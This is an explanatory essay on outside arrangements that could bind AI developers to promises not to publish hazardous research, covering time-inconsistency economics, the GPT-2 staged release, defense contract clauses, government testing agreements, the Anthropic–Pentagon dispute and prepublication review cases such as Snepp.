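# Outside commitments that hold AI developers to promises not to publish

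## Why would an AI developer need outsiders to hold it to a promise not to publish?

Publication restraint is the practice of withholding, delaying or redacting a method, a finding or a set of model weights because releasing it could do harm. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Physicists, cryptographers and biologists have long argued over when to hold results back, and AI developers have done so in earnest since 2019. Much of their research is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm, so there are usually good reasons to publish as well as reasons to withhold.

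A developer that promises not to publish may later find that publishing would now benefit it. A commitment device is an arrangement that someone sets up beforehand so that breaking a promise brings a penalty or is impossible. The device is external if someone the company doesn't control enforces it, so the company's own board, charter and internal policies don't count.

### What a developer can hold back

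Developers have roughly four things to withhold. The first two are training methods, meaning the algorithms and recipes that make one model better than another, and the weights those methods produce. The third is the results of dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can do things like help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. The fourth is discoveries that models now make themselves, such as the weaknesses in encryption that AI companies found and withheld in 2026. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that automated discovery may conflict with the norms of open science. It suggests structured access, in which trusted institutions pass identity checks and then work with AI scientists through a monitored cloud service.

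A developer can withhold research to different degrees. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks what a researcher can release in eight steps: the bare idea, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. Each step lowers the skill that a malicious reader needs. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) adds two further choices, when to release and to whom. A promise "not to publish" therefore means little until it specifies a step on the scale, because a company can withhold its weights and still reveal the method in a paper.

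### Why a sincere promise stops paying

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes the underlying problem, which economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best for its maker when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain announces that it will build no dams or levees there. People can see that once houses stand on the plain, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build houses, and army engineers then build the dams and levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone copy it, but if inventors expect that, fewer of them will invent.

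The argument has a short mathematical form. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in two periods, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S the objective that the policymaker wants to maximise. The public's choices follow from the functions X₁ and X₂, and x₁ depends partly on what people expect π₂ to be. When the second period arrives, x₁ is already fixed, so the policymaker picks the π₂ that satisfies

```
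(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0
```

The plan that was best at the outset satisfies a longer condition:

```
(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0
```

The extra term is the effect of the expected later policy on people's earlier actions. A policymaker who reconsiders the policy in the second period drops this term, because those actions can no longer change.

For an AI developer, x₁ is everything that others do because they believe the promise: a government shares threat information, a legislature holds off on writing a rule, a cautious researcher takes the job. By the time the company holds a dangerous result, it already has those benefits. Publishing cannot undo them, though the company may lose similar benefits in future. The company can make the promise sincerely and still break it. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker is well informed, has a fixed objective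 and wants only what is good for society, yet still departs from the plan. A company under pressure from investors is in a worse position, since its objective can change too. Outsiders who understand this will discount the promise from the start as what the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* calls "cheap talk".

A developer can make its promise credible by giving up some freedom. The Nobel Prize (2018) website's account of the economist Thomas Schelling's work gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his troops so that the enemy knows they cannot retreat. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) noted that the privileges of corporations include the "right" to be sued. Although this right looks like a liability once a suit arrives, a firm without it could hardly borrow or sign a contract, because nobody could hold it to its word. On this view, an AI company that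 accepts outside enforcement gains the ability to make promises others can rely on.

To deter a company from publishing, the penalty has to exceed the gain by enough to offset the chance of escaping punishment. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a result would gain a company G = $40 million, and that outsiders would detect and punish the breach with probability p = 0.5. If the penalty is F, breaking the promise is worth G − pF on average. A company that cares only about expected money keeps its promise when pF is larger than G, so F has to exceed G/p, here $80 million. A penalty of $60 million would be too small, even though it exceeds the gain, because the company would expect to pay only $30 million on average.

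| Gain from publishing, G | Probability of detection and punishment, p | Penalty must exceed G/p |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 0.5 | $80 million |
| $40 million | 0.25 | $160 million |
| $120 million | 0.5 | $240 million |
| $120 million | 0.25 | $480 million |

If a contract fixes the penalty at $90 million, the company has a financial reason to keep its promise only while G stays below $45 million. If a more capable model then yields a more striking result and G triples to $120 million, the company is $75 million better off breaking the promise. More capable models plausibly also produce more harmful findings. If they do, the promise fails at about the point where people most need it.

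### Where the temptation lies

G does not grow for everything, and for some things it is negative. A training method that puts a company ahead is worth more to it as a secret, so no outsider has to pay or threaten the company to keep it secret. In June 2026, The Information described frontier AI companies as having cut the amount of research they publish. Competition already gives companies much of the reason they need to keep methods secret, so a commitment device that covered only methods would mostly forbid publishing that companies do not want to do anyway.

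In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed several reasons why firms publish. Researchers like to work where they can present their results, since a public record raises their market value. Bostrom thought this motive was strongest among the most capable young researchers. A firm that wants to hire them has to let them publish. Firms also release ideas that raise the value of something else they sell.

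AI companies have an incentive to publish model weights because doing so can bring them users. According to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, an open model attracts developers who want to customise it, and its owner can learn from their use and improve the next version, at the risk of helping rivals. Prestige is a stronger incentive for publishing safety claims and scientific discoveries. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that companies still send their most significant technical work to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, because peer review gives it more legitimacy than a corporate blog does. The paper makes this claim to answer an objection to the policy it advocates, and it gives no count of papers as evidence. The claim also seems at odds with the general decline in publishing, though both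 could be true if companies publish less overall and choose what they still publish for the credit it brings.

Another reason to publish is priority, the credit for being first. *Planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter* describes a model in which scientists race to finish a project of several stages and earn credit for every stage that nobody has yet published. If the early stages earn more credit relative to their difficulty than later ones, each scientist publishes as soon as possible. The summary's author doubted that this fits AI development, where most of the profit comes from the last stages. The model may fit researchers better than the company, because a researcher can gain from a paper that costs the employer money. G can therefore have opposite signs for the company and its staff.

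### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see when a developer breaks a promise not to publish, because publication is public. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses open scientific literature as part of its nuclear safeguards, and that inspectors could monitor AI research in the same way.

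To detect a breach, an outsider must see the paper and know that the promise applied to it. If a company promised to withhold any method that gives a model some dangerous ability, the outsider must know whether the published method does this, but the company holds the test results. In the worked example, p = 0.5 might combine near-certainty that someone notices the paper, a 0.625 probability that they can then show the promise applied to it, and a 0.8 probability that the penalty follows.

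Excessive secrecy is even harder to detect. A company can cite danger to bury a result that is merely embarrassing or useful to competitors. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a similar point, that exceptions for hazardous information risk becoming "a cover for selective opacity" without a review procedure. The available evidence tends to come from departing employees. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports anonymous claims that OpenAI had grown cautious about publishing work on AI's economic downsides. It also notes that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research, said on leaving in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on every topic he cared about. These are allegations, and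 none concerns a dangerous method, but they suggest that a device that punishes only publication would not prevent excessive secrecy.

### OpenAI's Charter and GPT-2

The first well-known case is OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". This is a weak commitment because it is only a forecast. It doesn't say what would lead OpenAI to publish less, no one can enforce it, and almost any later decision would be consistent with it.

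OpenAI cited the sentence ten months later, on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 generated unusually coherent text by predicting the next word. OpenAI withheld the full version's 1.5 billion weights (also called parameters), along with the training code and dataset, saying it was worried about deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It did release a paper and a much smaller model, and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work.

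OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, which Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. It released the version with 124 million parameters in February, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full model after nine months. Between releases, it shared larger versions with four research organisations under a legal agreement that barred commercial use. One partner, a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute, found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own monitoring found discussion of misuse but no strong evidence of it.

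Meanwhile, other groups replicated the model, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. A student at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish a copy after talking with researchers, while a group at Brown University published one, partly to show that replication was feasible. Other developers released larger models before the last stage, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that the community would have a test case of a complete staged release.

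The episode shows that a company can slow itself down for nine months and that some others will do the same. It is weak evidence about promises, because OpenAI had not promised to withhold the model, it set the schedule itself, and its partners could inform the decision but not block it. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), later called the original concern "a misplaced worry", though one that led the company to its strategy of releasing systems step by step and learning from their use.

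Since then OpenAI's record has been mixed. In its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, it left out the model's size, architecture, data and training method. It gave both competition and safety as reasons, so readers can't tell how much each counted. In August 2025 it published the weights of two gpt-oss models. But according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* of December 2025, the company did not disclose commercial details such as its main sources of licensed training data or what it paid for them.

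OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model also divided researchers. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that developers have to weigh the misuse of what they release. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made the case for release, without claiming to settle the matter. Other critics thought withholding the model was futile, or a way to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya traced such disagreements to different beliefs about three questions: how bad misuse would be compared with the concentration of power that secrecy brings, whether holding back works when someone else will publish soon, and whether far more dangerous systems are close enough to justify building the habit early. The second question is empirical, and those who doubted that withholding GPT-2 would work were largely right.

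While the staged release was still under way, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at two top machine-learning conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey. About 59% agreed that research institutions should practise prepublication review (20% strongly, 39% somewhat). While 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. The survey question described review as serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, under a strong norm or policy. It did not mention an outside body with the power to order changes, so the 59% does not measure support for one. Respondents did, however, trust scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations most to shape AI in the public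 interest, and they trusted militaries rather little.

### Why a board may not be enough

There is a decent case for letting insiders enforce the promise. They see the test results first and understand them, and every additional outsider who reviews a dangerous finding could leak it. Some internal bodies also have real powers. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board effectively has the right to halt model releases, at least on paper, and its directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide.

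But a committee that decides each case on its merits has the discretion that Kydland and Prescott warned about, and a company can rewrite its own rules. In 2025 OpenAI stated in its safety framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted the critic Gary Marcus, who took this to mean that nothing the company said about safety was "carved in stone". The company has a point, since a limit that only one developer respects may protect nobody, but a promise with that clause binds only until a rival releases such a system. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, as Fortune (2026) reported from a tax filing released in November 2025. By then the nonprofit had given up almost three-quarters of its control to private investors and employees. In the 2026 principles, Altman promised to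 be transparent about when, how and why they change, but that promise does not prevent changes.

When he left, Brundage wrote in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that the difficulty of making credible commitments and verifying safety levels encourages companies to cut corners. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, arguing that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement. The record of voluntary pledges gives this some support. According to *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), researchers used public information to score 16 companies on their voluntary commitments, and the average company earned about half the possible marks. A low score can reflect poor disclosure as well as poor conduct, but poor disclosure also prevents outsiders from relying on a pledge, because they cannot check whether the company kept it.

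### Five conditions for an outside commitment

Moving enforcement outside the company does not by itself solve the problem. An external commitment device has to meet five conditions.

1. It needs a clear trigger. Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment, and tying a commitment to visible deeds. The Charter has an instructive near miss: OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building highly autonomous AI first. It offered "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. That sounds exact, but it is a forecast on which informed people could differ widely, and OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

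2. An observer must be able to see a breach. Schelling noted that a pledge of reputation is unavailable when the outcome cannot be observed. For publication this means access to the evidence on whether the trigger was met, as well as to the paper.

3. The penalty must be larger than the gain, after allowing for the chance of escaping it: pF has to exceed G, and to go on exceeding it as G rises. A reputational bond, the future income and trust that a company would lose if people saw it break its word, can make up part of F. A fine beyond the company's means adds nothing, because the company cannot pay it.

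4. The company must have no power to amend the terms alone. This also depends on who holds the other end. Schelling observed that a contract with a third party often just moves the bargaining, since the third party can agree to let the promisor go. Governments change their minds too. A 2023 US executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* records that this oversight disappeared when the administration changed.

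5. The device must cover everyone able to publish, including rivals, academics and the company's own departing staff. This may be the hardest condition to meet. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight high-end AI chips provide, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. If a rival is about to release the same result, the company that keeps its promise loses the credit and prevents little of the harm.

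## What can government contracts and partnerships require a developer to withhold?

The most familiar outside commitment is a government contract. An agency gives a company money, data or access on the condition that the company release nothing about the work without an official's approval. If the company publishes anyway, the agency can end the contract, claim damages and count the breach against the company's next bid. The company cannot change the terms alone, so a contract meets the fourth condition more easily than an internal policy does. How much the company withholds depends on the contract's wording and on what the company stands to lose.

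### The defense clause

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has a standard text for this. It is clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's procurement rules. The clause, *Disclosure of Information* (2016), covers unclassified information in any medium "pertaining to any part of this contract or any program related to this contract". The contractor may not release such information outside its own organisation unless one of three exceptions applies:

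- The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, has approved the release in writing.
- The information was already public.
- The information comes from a project that the officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

A company that wants to publish must ask at least 10 business days before the planned date and state what it wants to release, in what medium and why. The notice period used to be 45 days, until a rule change reproduced in Justia (2013). The clause gives the officer no deadline for answering and no standard for refusing. Because approval must be in writing, a company that gets no answer cannot publish. The company must also include a similar requirement in every subcontract.

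Suppose an AI developer takes a contract to adapt a model to find flaws in the Navy's software, and its engineers discover a general way to find flaws in any software. The method pertains to the contract, so they need approval to publish it. Whether the clause applies depends on who paid for the work, not on how dangerous the work is, so it probably would not apply if another team at the company had found the same method a year earlier with the company's own money. "Pertaining to" is broad, and a cautious lawyer might ask for approval anyway, but a company can keep most of its research outside the clause by choosing which team does which work.

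The exception for public information also lets a contractor publish a result once a rival has published it. That is sensible, because secrecy no longer protects much by then, but it means that how long the clause restrains a company depends on what others publish.

The clause specifies no penalty, so the government has to rely on its general remedies. Damages may be hard to prove, since it is unclear how much money an agency loses when a dangerous paper appears. Losing the contract is a more certain cost to the company. The contract Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 was worth $200 million. If a breach of a contract that size had a 0.5 probability of detection and punishment, as assumed earlier, the threat would deter a company only from publishing results worth less than $100 million to it, even if the punishment were losing the whole $200 million. The real threshold would be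 lower, because a company that loses a contract also saves the cost of doing the work.

### Fundamental research and the 1985 directive

The exception for fundamental research comes from a presidential directive known as NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The Reagan administration issued it when it feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting technology from American universities. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, had found that the Soviet Union obtained a good deal of US technology, but little of it through open university research. The directive therefore left the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, agencies must use classification. They must decide whether to classify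 before they award a grant or contract, and review their awards periodically. They may not otherwise restrict the conduct or reporting of such research if it is unclassified, unless a statute allows it.

The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

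For unclassified AI work, the directive's effect depends on who pays. If a university laboratory studies AI on a federal grant, the directive bars the agency from demanding a veto over its papers merely because they look dangerous. To restrict publication, the agency has to classify the work or cite a statute, though funders of risky biology research have since added their own conditions. The directive does not apply to research that a company pays for itself, so it neither protects nor limits the company's freedom to publish. The government can rarely classify such research, because President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it.

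Companies that do research with defense money can sometimes use the exception for fundamental research. The Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008), a memorandum that the DFARS clause cites, treats work paid for from the basic research budget as fundamental whether a university or a company performs it. The project must also involve no "covered defense information", which is unclassified information that contractors have to protect. Two respondents to the 2013 rule change asked that the parties settle the matter at the proposal stage, and the department agreed, according to Justia.

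Deciding early whether a project counts as fundamental research fits Kydland and Prescott's advice, because neither side yet knows what a paper might be worth. But the officer also decides before anyone knows what the project will find. If a team unexpectedly finds a dangerous method in a project labelled fundamental, it can publish the method without asking, unless the government classifies the work.

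A further difficulty with AI is that the definition depends on what researchers ordinarily publish, and AI companies now publish fewer of their methods than they used to. Competition can therefore take work out of the category even when the work is no more dangerous than before. The directive may also protect less than it seems to. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum, read carefully, contain a loophole. The exception for statutes is certainly wide, since it covers export-control law, which the Commerce Department used against two AI models in June 2026.

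### Testing agreements

Most dealings between AI developers and the US government are looser than a procurement contract. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for abilities that bear on national security. Under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

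NIST's May 2026 announcement describes evaluation, joint research and "voluntary product improvements". It mentions no limit on what a developer may publish, no terms for leaving and no penalty. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* noted that a company could break one of the 2024 memoranda without penalty, unlike the law California was then considering.

The agreements do provide an observer, CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so it can test a model's most dangerous capabilities. In the earlier worked example, outsiders had only a 0.625 probability of showing that a promise applied to a given paper. If access to test results raised that to 0.9, the overall probability of detection and punishment would rise from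 0.5 to 0.72, and the penalty needed to deter a $40 million breach would fall from $80 million to about $56 million. But CAISI would have to be willing to share what it knew with whoever enforced the promise, and someone would still have to impose the penalty.

### The framework for reviewing models before release

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, ordered agencies to build a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises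 mandatory licensing or preclearance for publishing or releasing a model.

The framework has stayed almost entirely secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. According to its *Complaint* (2026), a White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was finished and unclassified but that the administration would not broadcast it. Forlini (2026) reported that several large technology companies travelled to Washington the next day to review a draft. In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance blacked out and learned little except that two senior officials had taken part in the discussions.

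On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release another 30 records. They included a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The office refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. One of its grounds was the exemption for national security secrets, which seems to conflict with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. The public therefore cannot tell whether the framework limits publication, how a company can leave it or what the consequences of a breach would be.

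The government had already gotten developers to limit access to their models without any agreement. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy. Partners chosen by agencies regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. On 26 June, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch.

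The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argued from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Center is an advocacy group and a critic of the president, though it acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its argument is plausible for model releases, because a company that has just watched a rival lose its product in ninety minutes has good reason to agree to a request. But both episodes concerned who could use a model, and neither stopped the companies from publishing a training method or a discovery.

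### Does dependence on government business bind a company?

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether a company will do what an important customer wants. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts, drawing on the court's opinion.

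The government's response went far beyond the contract, which was worth $200 million according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The order described the government's record justifying these actions as "slim".

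That court found the Pentagon's actions unlawful in August. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 20 November Morse thought the full court would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case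 Next?*).

Anthropic was willing to lose the contract, and much else, rather than drop two restrictions. The appeals court that declined to block the supply chain risk designation in April called the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. If that is right, losing government business is too small a penalty to bind a large AI developer on a matter it cares about. But this was one company's choice, and Anthropic was defending a principle on which it had staked its reputation. A company that wanted to publish for profit would have less reason to accept the loss.

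The dispute also shows that the penalty can far exceed the value of a contract. A company banned from dealing with any defense contractor could lose many customers that have nothing to do with the military. Other developers will have noticed this, even though one court found the ban unlawful. But the Pentagon was using its power to make a company give up a restriction, so such pressure doesn't always favour restraint. An administration could also use it to make a company release a method.

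### A private contract for comparison

Companies can also bind each other. On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced new partnership terms under which Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's research, defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Those rights were to last until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most valuable work) or through 2030, whichever came first. The terms also let OpenAI release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, if they met capability criteria that the companies did not specify in the announcement.

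The announcement described a right to use confidential methods but did not state a duty to keep them confidential. Microsoft still has a strong interest in secrecy, because publication would give its rivals something it has paid for. It also has the lawyers to defend that interest and, as a shareholder and partner, sees more of OpenAI's work than most outsiders do. In these respects it is a better enforcer than CAISI. The provision on open weights comes closer to restricting publication than anything in NIST's announcements, because it ties the release of weights to what a model can do.

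But Microsoft's interest is commercial. It would want to protect a profitable training recipe, which OpenAI already has reason to hide, but it might not object if OpenAI published a dangerous finding about pathogens. The two companies can also change the terms whenever both want to, as they did in October 2025.

### Declining, leaving and waiving

One objection to all these arrangements is that a company can refuse to sign or walk away. The known terms differ a good deal on this.

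| Arrangement | Limit on the developer's publications | Who may end it | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the DFARS clause | Yes, for information about the contract | The government, at its convenience; the contractor has no matching right | General contract remedies |
| CAISI testing agreements | None announced | Not announced | None announced |
| Framework for covered models | Unknown | Unknown, though joining is voluntary | Unknown |
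| Microsoft–OpenAI terms of 2025 | Capability criteria for open weights; duties on methods not announced | Research rights end with the panel's finding or after 2030 | Not announced |

Leaving is harder under the DFARS clause than the objection assumes. A contractor that has signed an ordinary federal contract must perform it, and the clause sets no date after which the contractor may freely publish information about the work. The Pentagon's larger AI deals may be more flexible. Anthropic described its 2025 award as an "other transaction agreement", which falls outside most procurement rules, so the clause applies only if the parties include it. Parties to these agreements sometimes do. *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement*, from the defense company Textron Systems, contains nearly the same wording, with an "Agreement Officer" in place of the contracting officer.

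Declining to sign is easier, and the objection is mostly right on this point. Five leading developers signed testing agreements that appear to impose little burden on them. If CAISI also required them to clear dangerous papers, with a large fine for breach, some would probably not sign. The government can demand more in a voluntary agreement only if it offers something companies cannot get elsewhere.

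Legal protection is one benefit the government could offer a company in return for a duty to withhold information. GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the government opened in July 2026 to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, relies on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Protect Democracy notes that a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. But Congress let the protection lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and has since renewed it for short periods. A company has less reason to accept a lasting duty in return for protection that may disappear within months.

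The government may also release a company from its promise. Under the DFARS clause, a single officer can approve publication for any reason without telling the public. The government may also want secrecy for its own purposes. An intelligence agency, for example, may prefer to keep a software flaw secret so that it can exploit it, even when publication would help people protect themselves. The Center for American Progress worries about more obvious abuse. In its hypothetical cases, an administration gives one political party early access to a model before an election, or holds back a company's release to favour a competitor. It proposes mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a power for Congress to override restrictions.

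There is still a good argument for leaving such decisions with the government. In *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (2026), by Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, the political scientist Amy Zegart compares Anthropic to a fighter-jet parts maker that demands a veto over how the air force flies the jet. An elected government is accountable in a way a company is not, and it may know of threats that the company does not. Curt Langlotz, a professor of radiology, agrees that companies should not set military strategy but thinks the government should not threaten a company's existence over its values.

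Even if Zegart is right about who should decide, the government still needs rules that stop it from changing its mind for bad reasons, and the current arrangements include few. Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a competitor or a member of the public could not use it to challenge a waiver in court. They would also struggle to learn of a waiver while the framework stays secret.

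## Can the law make researchers clear their work before publishing it?

A procurement contract restricts a company only in the work it covers, and the company can decline to sign. US law can also restrict publication because of the person, invention or subject involved, whoever paid for the research. The best tested of these restrictions is the secrecy agreement that people sign before they see classified information. At the intelligence agencies, it usually requires prepublication review, in which signers submit a text to an outside body that may request or order changes before publication. This duty continues after they leave the job.

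### Secrecy agreements in court

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts are especially wary of prior restraint, an official order that blocks publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A year later, the government had more success in court against an author who had signed a secrecy agreement.

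Victor Marchetti, who worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969, sent an article about his experiences there to *Esquire* and six other publishers in March 1972. The government said the article contained secrets, and a trial court ordered him to submit all his writing on intelligence, including fiction, to the CIA thirty days before releasing it to anyone. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the secrecy agreement he had signed when he joined but narrowed the order. The CIA could refuse approval only for information that was classified and not already public. It had to answer within thirty days, and Marchetti could challenge a refusal in court. The court would decide whether the information was classified and whether it was already public, but not whether it deserved to be secret. Judge Craven disagreed with that limit and would have let an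 author try to prove that a classification was arbitrary.

The court also declined to enforce the oath Marchetti had signed on leaving where it covered unclassified information. He could still criticise the agency as long as he didn't reveal secrets. When he wrote a book, the government first ordered 339 deletions, then cut the number to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. Since the agency was willing to drop half its objections, those passages were probably not very dangerous.

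Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government sued and won, even though it conceded for the purposes of the lawsuit that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a majority of the Supreme Court held that Snepp had committed a breach of trust by denying the CIA the chance to check the manuscript, whatever was in it. The Court placed his profits in a constructive trust, which required him to hand them to the government. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

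The reasoning about the penalty is directly relevant to AI. The Court thought nobody could quantify the damage such a book does, and that nominal damages were "a hollow alternative, certain to deter no one". A trial for punitive damages might force the government to reveal the secrets it wanted to protect. Taking the profits avoids both problems because the government doesn't have to prove harm. The penalty also rises with the gain, unlike a fixed fine.

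Snepp's duty was also easy to police. If the promise is to submit every paper, outsiders need only check whether the author did so. In the earlier worked example, that would raise the probability that a violation is detected and punished from 0.5 to 0.8. Surrendering the gain would still be too weak a penalty on its own, because a company with a 0.8 probability of losing its $40 million keeps $8 million on average. The law has to add something, such as a fine or the loss of access to secrets. And an AI company's gain from a paper may consist of recruits, customers and prestige, which a court would struggle to trace to the paper and could not easily confiscate.

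Three justices dissented. Justice Stevens wrote that neither a statute nor Snepp's contract provided for this remedy, and that the agreement existed to protect secrets, which the government conceded the book had not revealed. His objection has some force. A rule that punishes failure to submit work for review is effective because it applies regardless of content, but this means it also punishes authors whose work is harmless.

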